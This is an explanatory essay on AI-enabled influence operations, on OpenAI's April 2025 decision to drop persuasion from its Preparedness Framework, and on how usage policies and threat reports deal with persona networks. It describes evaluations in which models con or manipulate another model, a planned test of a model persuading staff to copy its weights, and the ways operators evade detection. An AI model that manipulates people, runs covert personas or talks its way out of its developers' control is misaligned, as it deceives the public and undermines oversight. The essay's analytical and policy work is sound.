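# Autonomy thresholds for AI influence operations since OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework

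## Influence operations, persona networks and safety thresholds

An influence operation is a coordinated and at least partly covert effort to sway public opinion or political decisions. Governments, parties, hired firms and private groups run these operations at home and abroad, and now do much of the work on social media, through accounts whose owners pretend to be someone else. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write the posts and can increasingly operate the accounts. The companies that develop these models publish rules on which abilities make a model too dangerous to release without special protection. People disagree about whether those rules should cover the ability to run an influence operation.

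### What counts as an influence operation

A literature review whose abstract the Carnegie Endowment published (2019) found no common terminology for influence operations across industry, government and the media, and argued for a broader definition than most of those in use. The definitions that matter here all include concealment. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, define influence operations as "covert or deceptive efforts to influence the opinions of a target ...". They deliberately set no condition on whether the message is true or who sends it. OpenAI's current definition, in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), likewise depends on operators hiding who they are or what they intend. The definition in *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* allows for efforts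 that rely only partly on covert activity.

Concealment separates an influence operation from ordinary persuasion. A columnist who argues for a tariff under her own name may be very persuasive, but her readers know whose argument they are reading. Advertising is closer to an influence operation. Goldstein and colleagues compare operations to marketing campaigns, since both depend on resources and on getting content in front of the right people, but an advertisement usually has a visible sponsor. A company that paid for the same message to appear as the spontaneous opinion of strangers would be running an influence operation.

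Whether content is false is a separate question from whether it belongs to an influence operation. Many people spread falsehoods sincerely, and an operation can use true material. In the Russian case of 2026, OpenAI reviewed 36 articles on the website of a supposed research institute and found that the operators had apparently copied 34 of them from elsewhere, some from real academic work. In another case, described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), operators joined an argument that Americans were already having about AI and data centers, and deceived people about who was speaking. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, applies the same principle when it removes such networks, writing in its *Q4 2024 Adversarial threat report* that its investigators "focus on behavior, not content".

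Tech Policy Press' *Old Meets New in Online Influence* notes that the line between overt and covert influence can blur. A state broadcaster that uses its own name but secretly pays commentators to repeat its stories would be doing both.

Some operations have aims other than persuasion. Goldstein and colleagues list two, activating people who already hold a belief and distracting an audience from a story that would embarrass the operator. Distraction succeeds if it keeps people from considering the story, whatever they think of the distracting material. Some tactics barely involve argument. In 2021, for example, Twitter removed a campaign supporting the Tanzanian government whose operators had filed false copyright complaints against activists' accounts.

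### One operator and twenty accounts

A persona network is a set of fake online identities, each with its own character and history, that one person or team runs for a single purpose. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy describes much the same thing as "a network of inauthentic assets controlled by the same individual or individuals", where an asset may be an account, a page or a group. Meta reserves the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for sophisticated cases in which false identities are central to the operation.

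In a hypothetical example, a coastal town is about to vote on a new harbor, and a shipping company that would lose business hires a consultant to defeat the plan. She opens twenty accounts under false identities, including a retired ferry captain, a nursing student and a father of two. For two months the accounts post about football and the weather and follow real residents. When the harbor comes up, the captain doubts the dredging plans, the student writes that she was undecided until she read his comment, and the father asks why nobody on the council has answered. Residents who read the thread see what look like three neighbors who reached the same view separately. None of the comments has to be false about the harbor, or even especially well argued.

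Besides writing the comments, the consultant has to remember that the captain is a widower and that the student works nights. She must keep the accounts from replying to one another too quickly or in the same phrases, decide which of them should answer a skeptical resident, notice that parking draws more replies than dredging, and replace any account that the platform removes. This work is called orchestration, which means choosing which account acts, when and how, as distinct from writing its posts.

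A patient person could manage all this for twenty accounts with a spreadsheet, but would need staff for two thousand. Goldstein and colleagues list the number of hired writers and available accounts among the resources that limit an operation, and they describe how investigators have caught networks through copied text, a misused idiom or a repeated grammatical error. Operators who wanted scale without a large staff used crude automation. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) write in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that older networks relied on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts. Detection methods look for the suspicious similarity between accounts that these shortcuts produce.

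### What an agent adds to a text generator

A text generator does some of the writing for the consultant. She asks for twenty comments in twenty voices, gets them in seconds and pastes them in. She still makes every decision about where they go and what happens next.

An AI agent can take over some of those decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an AI that can plan to achieve goals, adapt as it works through multi-step tasks, and interact with its environment with little or no human oversight. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers build an agent by connecting a model to tools, such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface, through additional software known as scaffolding. The model then works in a loop. It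 plans a step, calls a tool to carry it out, and uses the result to choose the next step, until it reaches the goal or something stops it.

In the harbor town, the consultant would give the agent a goal and twenty passwords. The agent could search the local forum for a new thread, check its notes on the characters, and choose the student to reply. It would write her comment, post it through the browser, check for replies an hour later, and record what the student had claimed about herself. The agent's degree of autonomy would depend on whether the consultant approved every post, set a theme each morning, or checked in once a week.

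At the far end of that range is what Schroeder and colleagues call a malicious AI swarm. They give it five properties:

- its agents keep persistent identities and memories;
- they coordinate toward shared objectives while varying their tone and content;
- they adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to human responses;
- they operate with minimal human oversight;
- they can work across several platforms.

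Only part of the second property concerns the words themselves, and most of the rest is orchestration. The definition describes an anticipated threat, and its source carefully separates documented trends from projections. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, is similarly cautious. It treats the full capabilities of swarms as still emerging and raises the possibility that gaps in language and training data will hold back fully autonomous operations.

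### Rules for models and rules for customers

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model has them. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most such risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of the practices by law.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) illustrates the mechanism, with cybersecurity as the example. OpenAI first chooses risk areas, which it calls Tracked Categories. The three are cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement. For each one, the company works out how a model could contribute to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

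It then sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger required safeguards. A model reaches the "High" threshold in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate cyber operations from end to end against reasonably hardened targets. OpenAI tests for that ability during development and before deployment. The tests have to draw out everything the model can do, because a model that fails with clumsy instructions may succeed for a more skillful user. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), which compares the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks of the time, lists this full elicitation as a feature of all three.

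If a model reaches the "High" level, OpenAI commits not to deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. At the "Critical" level above it, the company requires safeguards even during development, whether or not it plans a release. Casper and colleagues describe thresholds in general as early warnings or red lines. In both cases, the developer acts before any customer has misused the model.

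A usage policy applies later and to different people. It sets rules for what customers may do with a developer's models, and the developer enforces them by monitoring use and banning accounts. OpenAI was enforcing rules of this kind when it terminated accounts linked to covert influence operations, as it reported in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024).

Handling influence this way has some merit. The consultant's twenty comments could equally be dialogue for a novel or practice material for forum moderators, and only their use turns them into an operation. Unlike a capability test before release, a usage policy can take that use into account. But the developer has to notice the misuse, and can enforce the policy only against customers whose activity it can see. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, and, as Casper and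 colleagues observe, can then modify and use it without restriction. The decision to release such a model is close to the developer's last chance to control it.

### Persuasiveness and autonomy

A developer that wanted a threshold for influence would first have to decide what to measure. One candidate is persuasiveness, or how far a model's words change minds. To test it, researchers ask people for their opinion on an issue, let some of them read the model's text or talk with the model, give others a human-written text or nothing, and ask again. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experimental settings. Schroeder and colleagues want frontier laboratories to submit their models to standardized persuasion "stress-tests", which is slightly odd because their own definition of a swarm depends far more on persistence and coordination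 than on eloquence.

The other candidate is autonomy, or how much of a campaign a model can run alone. A test would give the model the consultant's job on a simulated social network and record which parts it completed, how long it worked, and how often a person had to step in. An autonomy threshold would be a stated level of performance on such a test.

A model might write persuasively but fail to keep its personas consistent, or the reverse. One that writes flat prose but keeps two thousand characters consistent for months would look harmless on a persuasion test. Yet for an operator who only wants to distract, as Goldstein and colleagues point out, the quality of each message probably matters far less. The false consensus that Schroeder and colleagues fear also depends mainly on how many independent people appear to agree, since, on their account, citizens take their cue from peers more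 than from evidence.

There is precedent for measuring autonomy in a safety framework. The 2024 Google DeepMind framework that METR excerpts had two separate thresholds for cybersecurity. "Cyber enablement" concerned a model that could help an amateur carry out a sophisticated and severe attack, while "cyber autonomy" concerned a model that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organizations. Google DeepMind granted that people with limited expertise could already mount such opportunistic attacks, but it was concerned that automation would make them much cheaper and allow them at scale. The same reasoning fits the harbor town fairly well, since the consultant didn't need an AI to run twenty accounts, but an agent might make it much cheaper to run two thousand more.

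Unlike an intrusion into a computer network, however, a persona network can run flawlessly and still change nobody's vote. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on the Twitter operation that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran in 2016, which found that one percent of users saw 70 percent of its content and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues interpret this as a sign of the limits of human labor, which AI could help to overcome, but the findings are equally consistent with labor never having been the main obstacle. The available data do little to resolve the question, because researchers mostly have clicks and shares, which Goldstein and colleagues consider inadequate proxies for social influence. An autonomy test would therefore show whether a model can conduct a campaign, but not how much the campaign would achieve. Persuasion tests measure an effect on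 people whom the experimenters have already recruited, so they don't test whether a model can find an audience, which is a large part of an operator's work.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework and left influence operations to its usage policies. Should the framework cover autonomy in influence operations instead? A developer would then have to test how much of a persona network its model can run alone before releasing it. If the model could run most of the network and the safeguards were not ready, the developer would have to withhold it.

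## Why OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework

### The 2023 persuasion levels

Persuasion was one of four risk categories in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The others were cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI defined persuasion risk as the risk that model-generated content could convince people to change their beliefs or act on them. The definition covered live conversations as well as finished articles, and the category included tests of deception and social engineering.

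OpenAI set each level by the kind of human persuasion that a model could match. It reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human work, such as a one-to-one conversation with a grassroots campaigner or a highly polished podcast. A model that matches a certain grade of human persuasion could make everything up to that grade almost free to produce.

| Level | What the model can produce | OpenAI's rationale |
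|---|---|---|
| Low | Content about as persuasive as a low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little impact |
| Medium | Content that matches typical human work, such as an op-ed in a reputable outlet or a talk with a randomly chosen person | The effect would resemble hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams |
| High | Content as effective as a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes |
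| Critical | Content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest | Whoever controlled the model could use it as a weapon to dominate states, obtain secrets and undermine democracy |

Of the four risk levels, Medium best describes today's influence operations. A Medium model would give the consultant who wants to stop the harbor the large, cheap, moderately skilled workforce she lacks. Yet the framework let OpenAI release a Medium model with no further safeguards.

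The High threshold was far above Medium. It referred to a "country-wide change agent", which OpenAI did not define, though the phrase suggests a politician or preacher who can sway a whole nation. Most people who persuade for a living fall between that level and the writer of a decent op-ed, so a model could become more persuasive than nearly all of them and still be rated Medium. OpenAI did call its thresholds speculative and expected to refine them.

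OpenAI planned to score every model twice, once without safety measures and once with them. It could not release a model that still scored High with the measures in place. If a model still scored Critical, OpenAI could not develop it further, except to make it safer. Other requirements depended only on the score without safety measures. A model that scored High needed security strong enough to prevent its theft, and one that scored Critical also needed dependable evidence that it would not start Critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to.

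OpenAI worked through a hypothetical case in which a model scores High for persuasion risk. The testing team puts the score in its monthly report, and the chair of an internal Safety Advisory Group accepts it. OpenAI then stops its plans to release the model, and security staff prepare for likely attempts to steal it, including by foreign disinformation groups. The company adds safeguards, which might include restricting the model to trusted customers, until the score falls to Medium. An outside auditor confirms the result before the model is released.

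The beta also outlined possible tests, with placeholders for the results. In one, people would hold long-running conversations with a digital "friend", either a model or a real human, and researchers would compare how far their political beliefs moved. Another would test whether a model could persuade OpenAI employees to copy its weights, the numbers that make up the model, to a new location. OpenAI also planned to monitor real misuse by measuring how many users used the model for political persuasion and looking for election campaigns that relied on it.

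### Scores from o1 to GPT-4.5

OpenAI went on to report more modest tests in its system cards, the documents that accompany its new models. The *o1 System Card* (2024) rates the reasoning model o1 Medium for persuasion, based on four tests.

The first used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and reward replies that change it. OpenAI had its models answer existing posts. Human graders saw a post with either a model's reply or a persuasive human one, and rated how persuasive the reply seemed from 1 to 5. Across 3,000 ratings, the chance that a model's reply would outscore a randomly chosen human reply was roughly 80 to 90 percent for both o1 and the older GPT-4o. OpenAI reserved the word "superhuman" for scores above 95. The test did not measure whether the replies changed the graders' own minds.

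In the second test, people read pairs of short political messages as if on social media and chose the more persuasive one. The version of o1 without safety training won 47.1 percent of its contests against GPT-4o, so its better reasoning gave it no advantage here. The version with safety measures refused to write the messages.

The other two tests were games between models. In MakeMePay, the model under test plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays a person who has just received $100. Across 1,000 conversations, o1 was paid 27 percent of the time but collected only 4 percent of the money available. In MakeMeSay, the model has to lure GPT-4o into saying a codeword, such as "exhausted", and fails if GPT-4o can guess the word afterwards. Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models* puts o1's success rate at about 40 percent with safety measures in place.

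Scores in the games rose unevenly over the following months. OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, from February 2025, describes an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. Deep research received payments in 36 percent of its MakeMePay conversations but scored only 24 percent on MakeMeSay, where the smaller model o3-mini scored 62 percent. On ChangeMyView it scored in the same 80-to-90 band as its predecessors. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, published later that month, reports 57 percent on MakeMePay and 72 percent on MakeMeSay, the best results so far on both. GPT-4.5 got paid more often by asking for $2 or $3, but it collected less money overall than deep research.

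OpenAI rated both models Medium. The GPT-4.5 card reports only the two games, so its persuasion rating wasn't based on tests with human readers. The games measure how well the model tricks GPT-4o, which may not predict how well it tricks people.

OpenAI itself wrote in both February cards that it was reconsidering how to assess real-world persuasion risk, which depended not only on persuasive writing but also on how operators personalize content, distribute it at scale and present it to people over time. The influence operations it had detected on its platform often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance. OpenAI came close to admitting that the tests measured the wrong thing. A persona network creates repeated exposure by keeping many accounts active, and none of the four tests had a model run even one account.

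The Medium rating for deep research rested partly on this kind of practical consideration. OpenAI acknowledged that the agent wrote impressive arguments, but considered it ill-suited to mass campaigns because it was slow, used a lot of computing power and had low usage limits. A propagandist would prefer a tool that was cheaper, faster and less wordy.

Press reports at the time claimed that concerns about persuasion had delayed the release of deep research through OpenAI's API, which lets developers send requests from their own software. The claim is plausible, since usage limits protect less once customers can automate their requests. But the persuasion section of the system card does not mention the API, so it does not confirm the claim. OpenAI later made deep research versions of o3 and o4-mini available through the API, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research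 models*.

### The change of April 2025

OpenAI announced version 2 of the framework on 15 April 2025, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The new version kept cybersecurity and the biological and chemical part of the old weapons category, separated AI self-improvement from model autonomy, and removed persuasion entirely. OpenAI explained in its change log that it also removed the Low and Medium levels because they had played no operational part in its work.

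OpenAI gave three reasons for removing persuasion from its framework. First, it already had other rules and staff to address the problem. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, prohibits using them to manipulate political views, its policies restrict campaigning and lobbying, and its investigators look for influence operations. Second, OpenAI believed that many of the challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It pointed to its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, which sets standards for recording where media came from, and to its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California. Third, it reserved the framework for risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and said persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion".

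The first two reasons would also apply to the categories OpenAI kept. OpenAI monitors for misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and lists monitoring among the safeguards that a dangerous model may need. It also commits to working on public policy and pandemic preparedness if a model reaches the Critical level in biology. OpenAI kept biology in the framework despite both activities, so the decision to remove persuasion depends on the third reason.

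The bar for severe harm in version 2, thousands of people dead or gravely injured or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, was hardly new. The beta defined catastrophic risk with the same dollar figure and referred to severe harm or death for "many individuals" where version 2 has thousands. OpenAI had considered persuasion a possible route to harm on roughly this scale in 2023. What it added in 2025 was a set of five criteria, partly inspired by Meta's framework, that a risk must meet to become a Tracked Category:

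1. **Plausible.** It is possible to identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm, with frontier AI enabling it.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** There is a plausible threat model, meaning an account of how the harm would come about, that ends in severe harm.
4. **Net new.** Without frontier AI, the tools and resources of about 2021 would not produce the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or in the hands of that actor.
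5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm immediately once it occurs, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

### Persuasion against the five criteria

OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion fails or publish an assessment against each one. The assessment below is independent, and OpenAI may have reasoned differently.

Plausibility is the easiest criterion to satisfy, because it requires only an identifiable path to harm. A persuasive enough campaign could turn people against a vaccine during an epidemic, or inflame a conflict between two communities until it became violent. These paths depend on the decisions of many people, any of whom may ignore the campaign. That makes them less certain than the path from a pathogen to an illness, but they still meet the criterion.

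Whether persuasion is net new depends on how one describes the outcome. "A government misleads a foreign public" would fail the criterion, because states ran propaganda campaigns long before language models. But the criterion also covers cost and actor, and the whole 2023 scale was based on cost. "Two people with a small budget run a national campaign that once needed hundreds of staff" would pass, if a model could do the work.

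Measurement is a more serious obstacle. A Tracked Category needs tests that closely follow the potential for severe harm, and OpenAI said its tests did not account for distribution, personalization or time. An independent safety researcher who defended the decision anonymously to Fortune also said that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. But the difficulty may be specific to persuasiveness, since researchers can observe in a simulation whether a model can run a persona network.

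*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a long critique on the forum LessWrong, identifies the last criterion as the only technical explanation for the exclusion. The critique accepts the rule's purpose, since society can cope with harms that it can correct after they begin. But it argues that persuasion might be impossible to stop once it started, "because you (and others) would be persuaded not to." This is a good argument about Critical persuasion, where a model could convince almost anyone of almost anything, including that it was harmless. It is weaker for ordinary influence operations, which platforms can take down and opponents can expose, although voters can't easily reverse an election result if the exposure comes a week late.

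OpenAI also interprets this criterion broadly elsewhere. It tracks AI self-improvement as a "potentially irremediable" risk because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would be hard to follow and could have severe consequences that are hard to predict. Persuasion might well meet the criterion under an equally broad interpretation.

That leaves severity, which seems the most likely explanation. OpenAI begins the sentence excluding persuasion with the framework's focus on severe harm and refers readers to the definition, which covers only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A rigged or manipulated election qualifies only if it leads to one of these, and the 2023 rationales for High and Critical persuasion were mostly about elections, democracy and the control of states. On this reading, the category had never fit the definition well, and OpenAI removed the category when it could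 have changed the definition instead. Whether influence operations can kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars is a separate dispute, and OpenAI offered no evidence on it in April 2025.

None of this explains why persuasion did not become a Research Category. Version 2 introduced that status for capabilities that do not meet the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI commits to developing threat models for these capabilities, improving the tests, and sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. Five capabilities received the status, including Long-range Autonomy, the ability to carry out long sequences of actions without human direction.

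OpenAI demoted nuclear and radiological risk at the same time, explaining that it could not fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Because the risk was hard to study, the company kept it as a Research Category. Persuasion had measurement problems too, and in February OpenAI had written that it was actively reconsidering its approach to them. If measurement had been the only objection, a Research Category would have been the natural place for that work. Leaving persuasion out altogether suggests that OpenAI either saw little potential for severe harm in it or believed that its other teams were handling it.

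The immediate effect of removing persuasion was mostly a loss of information about how persuasive new models are. In the system cards from o1 to GPT-4.5, persuasion never rose above Medium, so the category did not block any of those releases. But it did require OpenAI to test for persuasion. Under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI promises to publish evaluations only for Tracked Categories, which do not include persuasion. OpenAI said it would continue to study the persuasive and relational capabilities of its models, but it did not commit to testing each new model or publishing a score.

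OpenAI expected to update version 2 of the framework. In June 2026, the version 2 announcement still had no notice of a replacement or of a change on persuasion, but this is only weak evidence that OpenAI's position was unchanged. A separate 2026 OpenAI governance document, written to explain how the company meets California and EU law, does include harmful manipulation as a risk area.

### Reactions

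Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, gathered responses for Fortune the day after the announcement. One of the more measured came from Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe. He saw a change of approach, in which persuasion might become a wider social and regulatory issue or part of OpenAI's existing usage guidelines for its models. He added that it was not yet clear how this would work in politics, because AI's persuasive power there was "still a contested issue".

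Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings and two other institutes, called the framework an example of the technology sector's hubris. She objected that the decision ignored context, because persuasion could be existentially dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI, or in authoritarian states. Her objection challenges the definition of severe harm, which depends on the number of victims and not on how vulnerable they are. Oren Etzioni, whose organization TrueMedia offers tools against manipulated content, thought it a mistake to downgrade deception while language models were becoming more persuasive. He also wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue, but gave no evidence.

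Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed OpenAI's openness but told Goldman and Kahn it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems were "inching up" on it. The record partly supports her. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that recent models had already reached Medium on persuasion. GPT-4.5 scored higher on persuasion than on cybersecurity, where it was still at Low, yet OpenAI kept the cybersecurity category. Results in the two games had also improved considerably. On the forum test, though, the models had stayed in the same band since GPT-4o, and none was close to shifting opinion across a country.

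The LessWrong critique focuses on future risks. Its author had counted persuasion among the best features of the 2023 beta, and noted that other laboratories' frameworks lacked it. The critique argues that OpenAI was treating persuasion as a mundane and reversible problem because it had been one so far, whereas a preparedness framework exists to track risks long before they become serious. It adds that no "society-level response" could cope with a model at the old Critical level, even if society knew in advance that one was coming. Low scores in 2025 don't answer this argument, but it does assume that persuasion at that level is possible, which OpenAI's tests could not show either way.

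Others thought the decision sensible. In a footnote to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post otherwise quite critical of the company, the author writes that dropping persuasion "seems right to me". The author still worries somewhat about manipulation and deception, but much less about changing people's views, which had been OpenAI's focus.

The anonymous researcher who spoke to Goldman and Kahn also found it reasonable to handle disinformation through OpenAI's terms of service. He considered persuasion more amorphous and ambivalent than a chemical attack or a computer intrusion. Goldman and Kahn illustrated that ambivalence with research from Cornell and MIT, which had found that conversations with chatbots could lead people to question conspiracy theories. A model unusually good at this would count as a hazard under a persuasiveness threshold, whereas terms of service can allow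 such conversations.

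## How usage policies deal with influence operations

Now that persuasion is out of its safety framework, OpenAI relies on the Model Spec to limit what its models will write, on its usage policies to define abuse, and on its investigators to find the people who commit it.

### The rules on political manipulation

OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, which ranks its instructions so that neither developers nor users can override the most important ones. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, these included "Don't facilitate the targeted manipulation of political views" in an earlier version. The version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), opens with red lines, one of which prohibits using the models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", for undermining human autonomy or for eroding participation in civic processes. In March 2026, OpenAI's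 *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still called the document the company's formal framework for model behavior.

A model can apply such a rule only to what it sees. If the harbor consultant asks for a comment in the voice of a retired ferry captain, the model cannot tell from her request that there are nineteen other characters. OpenAI tells its models to typically assume good intentions when a user's purpose is unclear. It also concedes that some abuses, such as spam and scams, are hard to prevent through model behavior because they depend on what people do with the content afterwards.

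Models also break rules that their developers have trained them to follow. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers against published behavior rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79 percent on average but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. This result is a rough indication at best, because GPT-4.1 is now an old model and the main scores came from models judging their own answers.

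OpenAI's rules for customers apply regardless of what the model will write. The *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, prohibit "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". Demobilization means discouraging people from voting. Separate entries prohibit deceit, spam and impersonation, so the policies also cover operations unrelated to elections. The *Usage policies* of November 2025 had the same political clause. OpenAI's October 2026 revision dealt mainly with other matters, such as the training of rival models and the protection of minors.

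OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines "political campaigning" as producing or distributing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may use ChatGPT to brainstorm slogans or draft a speech that a person will deliver. It may not generate messages for particular groups of voters, even if a person reviews them first. It also may not connect the model to a distribution tool or run a public chatbot that talks to voters. OpenAI also prohibits astroturfing, or faking grassroots support, which includes posting fake comments. The consultant's twenty comments would therefore break the rules even if she approved every word.

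OpenAI suggests that campaigns ask themselves whether they are building a workflow that creates messages at scale or automates their distribution. This question is much closer to an autonomy threshold than the old persuasion levels were, because the answer doesn't depend on how convincing the messages are. But it is about what a customer does, not whether a new model could run such a workflow by itself.

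### From a signal to a public report

OpenAI used to screen its customers' products in advance. According to the change log in its usage policies, developers needed approval for their applications until October 2022 and had to register them until that November. OpenAI then turned to automated and manual monitoring.

Monitoring has to produce a signal before anyone investigates. According to Futurism's *This is what it took?*, OpenAI was working in 2023 on a classifier, a program that sorts text by type, to flag political use of ChatGPT. In later cases, users' requests also contained clues. Some Russian-speaking users wanted English comments with no trace of Russian, and several operators asked for text without em-dashes, a punctuation mark that many readers take as a sign of AI writing. Other companies also provide leads, as Meta did for an operation that OpenAI named "No Bell".

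At this stage OpenAI can see prompts, answers and some account details, but usually not the purpose behind them. The October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. OpenAI's investigators therefore look for patterns of behavior across many exchanges.

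They also search the public internet for what the model produced. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes one such search, for comments generated by ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. OpenAI found that X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar had posted exact matches for many of the comments. It could not confirm how the comments got there. The ChatGPT users may have run those accounts themselves or given the comments to people who did, and a platform with login records is better placed to find out.

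Identifying the people responsible is harder still. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia or China, so operators there connect through VPNs, which disguise their location. Investigators have to rely on language, working hours and what users reveal about themselves. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI traced one group of accounts to what was probably a social media team at a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. A user in a second group described the accounts the group operated as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters. OpenAI could not determine which institution that group belonged to.

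OpenAI can then restrict or terminate the operators' access, as it explains in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), and users can appeal. A ban doesn't take down the operators' posts or stop them from using the same personas. Some operators also return. "Stop News", a likely Russian operation among the October 2025 cases, had come back after an earlier disruption. OpenAI found it using ChatGPT to write video prompts that seemed intended for other companies' models.

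Only the platforms can remove the personas, so OpenAI shares its findings with partners where it considers this appropriate. In the No Bell case, Meta banned Facebook pages that posed as African news outlets. OpenAI also puts invisible watermarks in the images its models generate. Platforms could use these to recognize the images, even in screenshots, but the watermarks don't help with text comments.

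Finally, OpenAI publishes a report, as it has done regularly since February 2024. The reports usually describe who the operators were, how they behaved, what they generated and what effect it had.

### What the threat reports show

Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported over 40 networks. That figure includes networks used for scams, hacking and surveillance, so it does not show how many were influence operations. Across all these types of abuse, OpenAI repeatedly saw operators "bolt AI onto old playbooks" instead of redesigning their work around it.

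The influence cases published from February to August 2026 mostly fit that description.

| Case | Use of ChatGPT | Work done by other means | Impact, as judged by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolling Stone (February) | Articles and comments defending an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina | People in several countries ran Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets | Low Category 4 |
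| No Bell (February) | Posts and long articles on African politics, favorable to Russia | News sites published articles under the name of an apparently invented academic | Low Category 4 |
| Fish Food (February) | Posts for Rybar and batches of comments | X and Telegram accounts, some with large audiences, posted the text | High Category 3 |
| "Cyber special operations" (February) | Editing of status reports for Chinese law enforcement | Hundreds of staff ran thousands of fake accounts, partly with Chinese AI models | Little visible impact for the campaign against Japan's prime minister |
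| Data Center Bandwagon; Tech and Tariffs (June) | Comments, cartoons, work reports and help with automation | Likely fake X accounts posted the content | Category 1 |
| International Burke Institute (August) | Promotional posts and replies to real users | Operators built a supposed research institute from mostly copied articles | Low Category 3 |

The categories come from the Breakout Scale, a Brookings measure of impact that runs from 1 to 6. A Category 1 operation stays on one platform and does not spread beyond its own accounts. A Category 3 operation uses several platforms and spreads to some extent among real communities, and a Category 4 operation reaches mainstream media. Trolling Stone and No Bell reached Category 4 because news sites published their articles. Both did badly on social media, and a typical Trolling Stone post on Facebook got fewer than ten reactions.

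The Rybar case offers a rough test of how much a post's text matters. One user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most successful was viewed over 150,000 times on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least successful was viewed 57 times on an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that follower count probably mattered more than the use of AI. Six tweets are a small sample, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to wording. A persuasion test would have missed the difference in audience size, and so would an autonomy test that gave every model a ready-made audience.

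The same user also asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for what appeared to be an election interference team in Africa, with local agents and large public events. The most ambitious of the user's proposed projects had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched these proposals.

The Chinese case is the largest, although much of what is known about it comes from one ChatGPT user. In mid-October 2025 the user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. OpenAI found matching hashtags and memes online. No YouTube video in the campaign had more than four views, and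 the most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. According to the user, platforms took down almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days. Those removals probably did more to limit the campaign than ChatGPT's refusal.

People still did most of the coordination in these cases. The instructions for Trolling Stone, for instance, called for 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress reports. One group in the June cases asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. OpenAI does not report whether the code worked or was used. Even if it was, having a model write such code is different from having it decide, hour by hour, which persona should post.

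### Acting before release and after it

For each Tracked Category, OpenAI must test a model before release and, if the model reaches the High level, have safeguards ready. The company writes a Capabilities Report on whether the model has crossed a threshold and a Safeguards Report on how well the safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision.

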